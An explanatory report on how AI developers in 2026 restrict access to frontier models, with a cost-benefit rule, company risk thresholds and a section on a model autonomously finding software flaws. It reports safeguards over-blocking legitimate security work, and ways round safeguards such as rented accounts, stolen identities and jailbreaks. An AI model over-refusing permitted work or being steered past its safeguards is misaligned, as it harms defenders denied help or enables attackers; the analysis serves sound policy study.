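# Restricting access to frontier AI models to prevent misuse by anonymous users

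## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

Restricting access to an AI model means limiting what some users can do with it, or refusing them access altogether, to prevent misuse. Developers mainly restrict frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Harmful and harmless requests often look the same. OpenAI's February 2026 announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, gives the example of the prompt "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type this to fix the code before anyone attacks it, but an attacker could type the same words about someone else's code. The provider can't tell from the text whose code it is, so it can't refuse the attacker without also denying the programmer a useful tool. Developers have therefore begun to consider who is sending a request as well as what it says.

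A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit take different skills, and many vulnerabilities never get an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, which makes it valuable to an attacker because nobody has written a fix. Requests like the one in OpenAI's example are dual use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. Requests about biology can also be dual use. For example, a vaccine laboratory may ask how a virus enters a cell.

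How dangerous an answer is depends partly on uplift, the extra ability a model gives a user beyond the best alternative available without it. If a textbook or a free model would have helped an attacker just as much, the uplift is zero, even if the answer looks alarming. Safeguards are the measures a provider uses to prevent misuse. OpenAI described two for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, its strongest cyber model in February 2026. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and it ran classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor traffic for signs of suspicious activity. It warned that both might interfere with legitimate security work.

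### How people reach a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A user either sends requests to a computer that holds the file or has their own copy. This difference largely determines what use a developer can monitor and what access it can revoke.

| Route | What the developer can see | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Chat account on a website or app | Messages, answers, sign-up and payment details | The account, or particular abilities of the model |
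| Programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests | The same text and the customer's details, but often not who the customer's own users are | The customer's access, or particular abilities |
| Cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Microsoft | What the reseller's system and the customer's settings pass on | Access to the model, through the reseller |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing |

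In the middle rows, a developer may know exactly who its customer is but not who is using the model, because the customer has built a product that thousands of strangers can type into. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which loosens Claude's cyber safeguards for security professionals, does not yet allow the looser settings in any product whose customers can prompt the model themselves. Resellers raise a related problem. Amazon's service, Bedrock, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so for now Anthropic offers the program there only to organisations that already have an exemption from its data-retention rules. On Google's cloud platform, customers must first turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

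Even a developer that serves its users directly can review only the records it has kept. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's most restricted line of models, the company keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some customers with confidential information have an agreement that Anthropic keeps nothing. As a compromise, the company plans to run automated monitoring on prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own storage.

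Developers cannot partly restrict access to a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, under a licence that permits commercial use (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*). Google cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can run it on a private machine or retrain it, which may remove the refusals that Google trained in.

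### Degrees of anonymity

An anonymous actor is a user whose real identity the provider does not know. That covers several quite different situations.

At one extreme, the user has no account, either because the model runs on their own hardware or because a chat service does not require one. Users are less anonymous with a pseudonymous account, which gives the provider an email address and perhaps a payment card. The provider cannot name the person, but it can link their requests over time and notice patterns. A false or stolen identity gives the provider the wrong name, as does a rented account, where a real person passes the checks and then lends out the login. These are arguably worse than an honest pseudonym, since the provider may relax its safeguards because it trusts the name.

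Verification is meant to close that gap. Anthropic asks an individual applicant for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It asks an organisation for its legal name, address and business registration number. An organisation has more to lose than an individual and has more public records to check, but verifying it does not identify which employee is using the model. That is presumably why Google DeepMind's equivalent scheme, the *Fairwind Program*, requires partners to authenticate each user separately and track what employees do with the model.

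Attackers differ in which levels of restriction they can get past. A lone novice can download an open-weight model or open an account under an invented name. To get past stricter checks, the novice needs to buy or borrow someone else's identity, which costs money and means another person knows about it. A criminal group that already commits fraud will have stolen identities and can register a company, though it will find it harder to give that company a convincing history. A state intelligence service can get past nearly all the restrictions. It can issue genuine passports in invented names, run a front company for years, or take over the login of an employee at an approved organisation.

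Identity checks therefore filter attackers by their resources more than by their intentions. They are still useful because the novices they stop most easily usually have the most to gain from a model's help, while state services employ their own experts. This argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) rated Claude Mythos Preview above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a model that capable can help experts too, if only by letting them work faster and at larger scale. Verifying a user's identity also does not establish what they intend to do. Most anonymous users are harmless, and a verified employee can still use a model against a former boss.

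### The range of restrictions

The bluntest restriction is for the developer to keep the model in-house, which prevents outsiders from using it for either attack or defense.

A developer can soften this by offering the model to partners it chooses. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software. Anthropic said at the time that it had no plans to make the model generally available. Choosing partners individually almost entirely avoids the problem of anonymous users, but it excludes everyone else. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

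Another approach is to let anyone open an account but block certain topics. Anthropic's Claude Fable models work this way. When a user asked the first of them, Fable 5, a high-risk cybersecurity or biology question, the system could pass it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had set the blocks conservatively and that some legitimate security work would also be diverted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The restriction therefore lies in the safeguards around the weights, and the developer can adjust it without training anything new. For work outside the blocked areas, the loss in performance can be slight. On a test of scientific research tasks run by AI agents, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6%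 for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This result doesn't show how much security researchers lose, because their everyday work falls within the blocked areas.

A developer can unblock the topic for such people once it has checked who they are. This is called a trusted access programme, and it can be narrow. Anthropic's cyber scheme, for example, adjusts only the cyber safeguards and leaves the biology ones in force. The company can also reduce or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

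Finally, a developer can limit customers to finished work produced with the model, without giving them access to the model itself. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to run what it calls a managed service. The firm's staff operate the model and review its output, and the client receives the completed product without ever prompting the model or seeing its raw output. A client with bad intentions then has to get a harmful request past the firm's staff. The drawback is that the client cannot explore ideas with the model or ask it follow-up questions directly.

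Any of these restrictions can be temporary. On 28 October 2026, Google released its Gemini 4 Carbon model only to selected cyber defenders, promising a broad release "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and worked on the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). The broad release came thirteen days later. A restriction that short gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on what they can repair in about two weeks.

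### From GPT-2 to the cyber models of 2026

The best-known early attempt came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) in May, and later versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts four sizes released over nine months. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners studied what might go wrong. They found minimal evidence of misuse, which was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for publishing the larger versions.

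People disagreed about whether the delay was prudent or pointless. The lack of evidence of harm does not settle the question, because it would be the same whether the precaution worked or the model was too weak to do much harm. Staged release restricted access only temporarily, since OpenAI could not withdraw the full weights once they were public.

In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, coined that term for an alternative to handing over an AI system. The developer keeps the system and lets users interact with it at arm's length, limiting what they can do and trying to stop them getting round the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that this works best through cloud services, because users can tamper with software on their own machines. It also works only while the developer keeps the model's weights secret. In 2022 Stability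 AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

The restrictions of 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity, and the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, at first took different approaches. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners it had chosen. A week later, OpenAI added tiers to the access scheme it had started in February, so that users who passed stricter checks could use GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. In *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Axios described OpenAI as facing similar risks but trying to spread its tools more widely among defenders. Limiting access to a few partners leaves out most of the people who defend networks, but opening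 it to many verified users will sooner or later let in someone who should not have it.

The gap then narrowed from both sides. In May, OpenAI released its next cyber model in a limited preview (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). By June, more than 200 companies and governments had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public while keeping the unblocked version, Mythos 5, for vetted partners (a US export-control order interrupted even that for a time). On 1 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI would hold back some capabilities of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. In October, Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing with a three-tier scheme that security teams can apply to join.

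In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer the public a leading model and give vetted users access to more. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply and pass its checks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November through its API and to subscribers of its work and coding products (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Its specialised GPT-6 Cyber went at first to a select group of the customers approved for offensive-style security testing, with the rest to follow within weeks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). It reserves its dedicated cyber models for members of the Fairwind Program, which has more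 than 650 members according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

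## A test for when a capability justifies restriction

Restricting a capability is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs the legitimate users who lose access. OpenAI accepted that there is such a cost when it limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in September 2026. It acknowledged that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A developer can compare the two sides with a simple rule:

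Harm averted = A × q × L × r

Cost = D × B × f

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Malicious users who would get access under general release, when anyone can open an account |
| q | The added chance that each of them causes a serious incident |
| L | The average loss per incident |
| r | The share of malicious users whom the restriction keeps out |
| D | Legitimate users who want the capability |
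| B | Its value to each of them, beyond their best alternative |
| f | The share of them whom the restriction wrongly excludes |

Restricting a capability is justified if the harm prevented outweighs the drawbacks over the same period, such as a year. The rule applies to one capability at a time. Anthropic can block high-risk cyber requests in its Fable models and leave everything else alone, so it doesn't need to ask whether the whole model is too dangerous.

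### What lies behind each term

The loss, L, depends on how much damage an incident does and whether anyone can undo it. If an attacker locks a company's files, the company can restore them from backups, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread between people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company's models need extra safeguards, considers reversibility when selecting which risks to track. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm, can measure the capability, and believes older tools could not have produced the same outcome. The harm must also either strike at once or be impossible to remedy in practice.

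A developer can also reverse its own decision if it hosts the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that framework, treats the misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before large-scale misuse does, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is persuasive for fraud and routine hacking, where small incidents are common, but much weaker for biology, where the first serious incident might be catastrophic. Withdrawing the model also doesn't remove anything an attacker has already obtained from it, such as a working exploit.

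The term q measures uplift, which is the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the model and without it. An attacker who would succeed 3% of the time with free tools and 4% with the model contributes one percentage point, not four. Developers who test only what their model can do, and not what people can do without it, will overstate q.

Uplift also affects how many people the calculation must include. Skilled attackers are few, and many can already do harm. A model that lets unskilled people attempt the same things adds a much larger group. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's models could significantly expand the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks. If a model raises the chance of causing an incident by a tenth of a percentage point for each of a thousand novices, it adds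 as many expected incidents as raising it by ten points for each of ten experts, though the experts' incidents would probably be worse.

B, the value to defenders, is easy to underestimate. Counting only what a security researcher earns or saves leaves out the benefit to everyone who runs the software the researcher repairs. The maintainer of a small, unpaid open-source project may have the highest B of anyone but the least evidence to offer an access committee.

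The test has no separate variable for how quickly defences adapt, but adaptation changes the other variables over time. Once software makers have fixed the flaws that a model can find, the same model is less useful to attackers, and q falls. Makers can often write a fix within days, but a hospital or a power company may take years to install it. Defences against a new disease usually take longer still, since somebody has to develop, test and manufacture them. A short restriction therefore helps most where defenders can use the time, and a developer should redo the calculation as defenders catch up.

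Finally, r is the share of malicious users who end up without the capability. It is lower than the share who fail an identity check, because some who fail will rent an approved account or find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that general release would give 500 malicious users access to a capability each year, that the capability gives each of them an extra 1% chance of causing a serious incident, and that an average incident costs $20 million. General release would then cause five extra incidents a year, with losses of $100 million. A restriction that keeps out 60% of the malicious users would prevent $60 million of those losses.

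Suppose also that 20,000 legitimate users want the capability, each values it at $10,000 a year, and the restriction wrongly excludes a quarter of them. Those 5,000 people lose a total of $50 million a year. The restriction is still worthwhile because its benefit exceeds that loss by $10 million.

Now suppose that another company releases a similar model without restrictions. Attackers have a better alternative, so the first company's model adds less to what they can do, and q falls by half, to 0.5%. The harm averted falls to $30 million. If the cost is still $50 million, the restriction now does more harm than good, even though the model's capabilities have not changed. How long a restriction can remain justified therefore depends largely on how soon similar unrestricted models appear, which is an empirical question.

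This reversal assumes that B stays the same. But defenders can use the rival model too, so B should also fall. If B halves as well, the cost is only $25 million and the restriction is narrowly worthwhile again. The rival model changes the answer only if it helps attackers more than it helps the defenders the first company turned away. That is quite plausible, because a bank or hospital may be unable to send confidential code to an unfamiliar foreign service, while a criminal will not mind using one.

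Better vetting can also make a restriction worthwhile again. With q at 0.5% and B back at $10,000, cutting the share of wrongly excluded users from 25% to 10% lowers the cost to $20 million, below the $30 million of harm averted. The developer can therefore respond to a rival's release either by lifting the restriction or by wrongly excluding fewer users.

Multiplying by r also assumes that the people kept out are as dangerous, on average, as those who get in. This will rarely be true, because identity checks mostly stop attackers with few resources. Suppose the 300 people kept out would each have gained 0.5% and the 200 who get in each gain 1.75%. The average is still 1%, but the restriction averts $30 million of harm, half the original figure. If novices gain the most, multiplying by r underestimates the harm averted. With 1.5% for those kept out and 0.25% for the rest, the average is again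 1%, but the restriction averts $90 million. Whether vetting is worth its cost can therefore depend on which attackers the model helps most, even when the total danger is the same.

### When the average misleads

The $20 million in the example is an average, which is a poor guide when a few incidents account for much of the loss. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 serious incidents cost $10 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is still about $20 million, but half of it comes from an event that would happen about once in 200 years at a rate of five incidents a year.

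An analyst who had watched for a decade would have seen about 50 incidents, with a 95% chance that none of them was the enormous one. The recorded losses would then average $10 million. Using that figure in the rule, the analyst would estimate $30 million of harm averted against a cost of $50 million, and would recommend lifting a restriction that is worthwhile. If the rare incident would cost $100 billion instead, the true average is about $110 million and the restriction averts $330 million a year, but ten years of records would probably look the same.

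Averages can also understate the harm of a catastrophe. An economy can absorb a thousand losses of $10 million because insurers, governments and unaffected firms can still pay for repairs. A single $10 billion loss may overwhelm them, and no payment can compensate the people who die. Before calculating averages for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, a developer should ask whether the worst outcome is plausible and how confident it is that its safeguards would prevent it.

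The opposite danger is that a large enough imaginary loss can justify restricting anything. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-dollar disaster adds $1,000 to the expected harm from each malicious user, and nobody can rule out a chance ten thousand times greater. OpenAI's requirement of an identifiable causal path is a reasonable protection against this, because the company must describe how the disaster would happen and experts can then dispute the steps.

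### How the companies define their thresholds

The leading developers publish thresholds rather than calculations like the one above. These thresholds describe what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. Most describe abilities in words, but xAI and Magic rely more heavily on test scores.

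OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds only for severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each risk has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what the company calls catastrophic risks and has separate thresholds for existing and new chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and METR quotes from version 3.0 of the company's framework.

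| Threshold | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | It gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | It can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | It lets an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
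| Anthropic, existing weapons | None | It can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | None | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1, as quoted by METR | The framework treats cyber as a separate category | It gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |

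OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this wording vague and objects to the word "automating", since a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could work without them. The objection fits the rule above, because a model that helps an attacker do ten times as much raises the expected harm even if a person remains involved.

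All these definitions concern harm. They describe who might gain (novices, experts, poorly funded groups), how much help they would get and how bad the result could be, which correspond roughly to A, q and L. DeepMind's wording is closest to the rule because it refers directly to added expected harm. None of the thresholds includes how many defenders want the capability or how many of them a restriction would exclude. Anthropic does consider benefits at a later stage, because its policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

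The thresholds also differ from the rule in how they treat alternatives. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model that has crossed a threshold stays across it even after rivals have released equivalents. The rule compares the model with what attackers can get today, which is why its result changed in the worked example. Developers can use a fixed baseline to judge how dangerous the technology has become, and a current one to judge how much their own restrictions can still achieve.

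The threshold for severe harm differs even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That $1 billion is less than a hundredth of the financial damage that the *Preparedness Framework* requires. Yet the *Frontier Governance Framework* reuses much of the *Preparedness Framework*'s wording for its cyber and biology tiers, so OpenAI ties similar descriptions of capability to very different amounts of harm.

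### What the thresholds decide

In 2026, crossing a threshold has not always led to restricted access, and models below the threshold have not always been safe to release.

OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT‑5.3‑Codex. The rating required OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release, but ordinary customers could still use the model. At the same time, OpenAI introduced its identity-based access scheme for users whose work the safeguards would obstruct.

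On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level at which its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), after experts had watched the model turn unknown flaws in a well-protected browser into a working attack. Two days later it released Astra broadly, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

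OpenAI therefore responded to the highest rating on its scale by delaying release for several weeks and strengthening its safeguards, and then made the model generally available. It restricted only the most advanced cyber work, first to a small group of testers and then to members of a vetted programme. It expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and warned that they might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security.

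Anthropic, by contrast, has restricted a model when no threshold required it. In September 2026 it released Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The model had not reached the company's next risk tier, and the company's policy lists no threshold for cyber capabilities. Anthropic had written in June that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but that judgement was not based on a threshold listed in the policy.

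Thresholds mainly determine how much work a developer must do before release, not who gets access. OpenAI's framework gives the company three ways to show that malicious users will not cause severe harm. It can argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. A company can therefore pass the test with a model that anyone may use if its refusals and monitoring are strong, or by admitting only people it knows if its classifiers are weak.

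This explains how Anthropic could change course so quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The public version was more capable than any model Anthropic had previously released to everyone, so the danger remained, but the company had become more confident that it could block dangerous requests without blocking others. In terms of the rule, r had become achievable at a much lower f.

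Exemptions for trusted users then restore access for people who are wrongly blocked. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed relaxing safeguards for partners based on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was (Anthropic, 2026). Its current policy lists such exemptions, alongside the classifiers, among the protections against existing chemical and biological weapons.

### Marginal risk

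The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds given that everyone else's models already exist. When the next-best alternative is a rival's product, q measures this marginal risk. Developers increasingly appeal to marginal risk because it can justify releasing a model that would be unacceptably dangerous if it were the only one.

The marginal risk argument is sound for a single decision, because if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, refusing it prevents nothing and still inconveniences defenders. It becomes a problem when every developer reasons this way. Suppose two companies release equally capable models. Each can truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is close to zero, since an attacker it turned away would have used the other's model, even though the two companies together have caused all of the harm.

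Anthropic rewrote its policy because of a version of this problem. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in the most capable models. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks.

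Both companies limit their use of the argument. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

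These conditions prevent a developer from being the least careful in the industry, but they still let its standards fall gradually if it only stays slightly safer than whichever developer is least careful. How much this matters depends on whether developers influence each other. If rivals tend to copy a restriction, it prevents more harm than the rule accounts for, because it also keeps attackers away from the rivals' models. If rivals ignore it or advertise their own openness, the rule is about right. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved their strongest cyber abilities for selected users, but they also released Fable 5.1 and Astra to the public two days apart.

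### Promoting, managing or denying access

The rule also helps to decide how strict a restriction should be. Differential access is a strategy of distributing AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Its advocates distinguished three approaches in 2025. They criticised developers for basing access decisions on how a capability might do harm, without systematically asking which defenders could use it safely.

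The most open approach is to promote access, which means making the capability widely available and encouraging defenders to adopt it through early access, subsidies or partnerships with security firms. This suits capabilities that carry little risk or that open-weight models already match. The encouragement is needed because many of the organisations that most need better security have no staff to set up a new tool, so removing a restriction reduces f to zero without giving them anything they can use.

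Managed access is meant for capabilities of medium and somewhat higher risk. The developer checks who its users are and gives different groups access to different capabilities. This costs more to administer and slows adoption, so its advocates suggest giving priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies.

Under deny by default, only a few defenders get the capability, after rigorous vetting and with continuous monitoring. The advocates reserve this for the highest risks, such as abilities that would give an attacker the power of a state. The developer can still share some of the benefit by letting researchers work under supervision or by releasing weaker tools based on the model. At the extreme, only the developer and governments would have access. Even then, the advocates think the aim should be to give defenders an advantage. A developer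 may also use different approaches for different users.

The invented figures from the worked example show how the best approach can change. Suppose, as before, that managing access keeps out 60% of malicious users and 25% of legitimate ones. Suppose also that denying access by default keeps out 90% of malicious users and 80% of legitimate ones. Promoting access keeps out nobody, so it counts as zero if we ignore any gain from the promotion itself. The table gives the harm averted minus the cost, per year.

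| Approach | Original example | q falls by half | L is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Manage access | +$10 million | −$20 million | +$550 million |
| Deny by default | −$70 million | −$115 million | +$740 million |

Each approach is best in one column. Denying access by default becomes better than managing it once the average loss exceeds about $73 million, because the harm prevented by stopping more attackers then outweighs the loss to the many defenders it also excludes. A developer that asks only whether restriction is better than general release would miss this. In the right-hand column, both restrictions are much better than general release, but choosing the weaker one would cost $190 million a year.

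### Can anyone measure the inputs?

The obvious objection to the rule is that most of the numbers are unknown. A is a guess because criminals cannot be reliably surveyed. Laboratory tests measure what a model can do, not how likely a given user is to cause an incident. L depends on events that may never have happened.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also requires judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls this decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Some tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it is above. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted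 that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model might reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. This approach is sensible when the possible loss is enormous and safeguards impose little burden. But the thresholds don't account for the harm to defenders from restricting access, so uncertainty always favors restriction. A developer that applied the policy to moderate risks would block a great deal of useful work on weak evidence.

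A developer with poor estimates can still use the rule by finding the value of q at which the decision changes. In the worked example, the restriction is justified whenever q is above about 0.83%. Experts who can't agree on a value for q may still agree that it is well above or well below that figure, and then the developer needs no better estimate. If their range runs from 0.2% to 2%, the harm averted could be anything from $12 million to $120 million, and the rule can't settle the decision. The developer should then look for a cheaper restriction, such as blocking a narrower set of requests, or impose a short one and gather evidence while it is in place.

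Some of the inputs are also much easier to measure than others. A provider knows how many people applied for access and how many it refused. It can check a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were mistakes, and hire testers to try to bypass its controls. That gives it reasonable estimates of D and f and a rough one of r. Providers can therefore estimate the burden of restriction, even though companies publish much more about the danger.

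### Developers grade themselves

A harder objection is that the company that profits from a model also decides how dangerous it is. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank, credited OpenAI with unusually full disclosure about Astra, including facts against its own interest. But the institute also pointed out that Critical is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI", and that nobody outside the company can tell whether it corresponds to another developer's rating.

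The companies' internal procedures offer limited reassurance. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Anthropic has promised a full external review of a risk report only if the report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that was dangerous only because of its cyber abilities would not trigger this review automatically, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time.

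OpenAI can also change the scale. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, eleven days after it had announced that Astra might be Critical. Models have changed so much since April 2025, when the framework was published, that OpenAI has good reasons to revise it, but doing so while a model is approaching the top level invites the suspicion that the company is fitting the standard to the model.

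A developer's estimates could be biased for or against restriction. A developer earns more by selling a capability widely, and strangers bear most of the harm from misuse, so the developer has a reason to underestimate A, q and L. But the public will blame it for an attack that its model made possible and will never hear about the attack that an excluded defender could have prevented. A reputation for building models too powerful to release may also be good for business. These pressures vary by company and over time, and an outsider cannot correct for them without seeing the estimates.

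Writing down the rule makes the estimates easier to challenge, although the conflict of interest remains. For example, a security researcher can count refusals among colleagues to dispute a claim that the restriction wrongly excludes only 5% of researchers, but could not dispute a "holistic judgment" this way.

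## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

The companies that restricted their models in 2026 did so mainly because the models had become good at attacking software. An attack takes several skills, and the test can justify restricting one of them without justifying restrictions on the others. Someone who breaks into a company normally has to find a flaw in its software, confirm it, write an exploit, and then move through the company's network to something valuable, such as customer records. Defenders also find and confirm flaws, but they can then fix them without writing an exploit.

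An attacker has to complete every step, so the overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each one, and a model adds most to the danger at the step where attackers were struggling. The numbers in this example are invented and leave out confirmation, which mostly saves time. Suppose an attacker with free tools finds a suitable flaw half the time, manages to exploit it 2% of the time, and then gets through the network half the time. The attack succeeds in 0.5% of cases. Raising the chance of finding a flaw from 50% to 90% increases the overall chance to 0.9%, while raising the chance of writing an exploit from 2% to 40% increases it to 10%. The uplift, q, is therefore 0.4 percentage points if the model helps with finding flaws and 9.5 points if it helps with exploiting them.

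### Finding a flaw

Anthropic's researchers published the most detailed account of how a model searches for flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code, the readable text that programmers write, in a container cut off from the internet. They used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. To stop it finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw.

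Some of the flaws it found were more than 15 years old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service, for 16 years. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. A 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD could let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server. A flaw's age doesn't indicate how dangerous it is, however. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

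The searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, which averages less than $500 each if "several dozen" means about 40. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000, which a small software company or a criminal group could afford.

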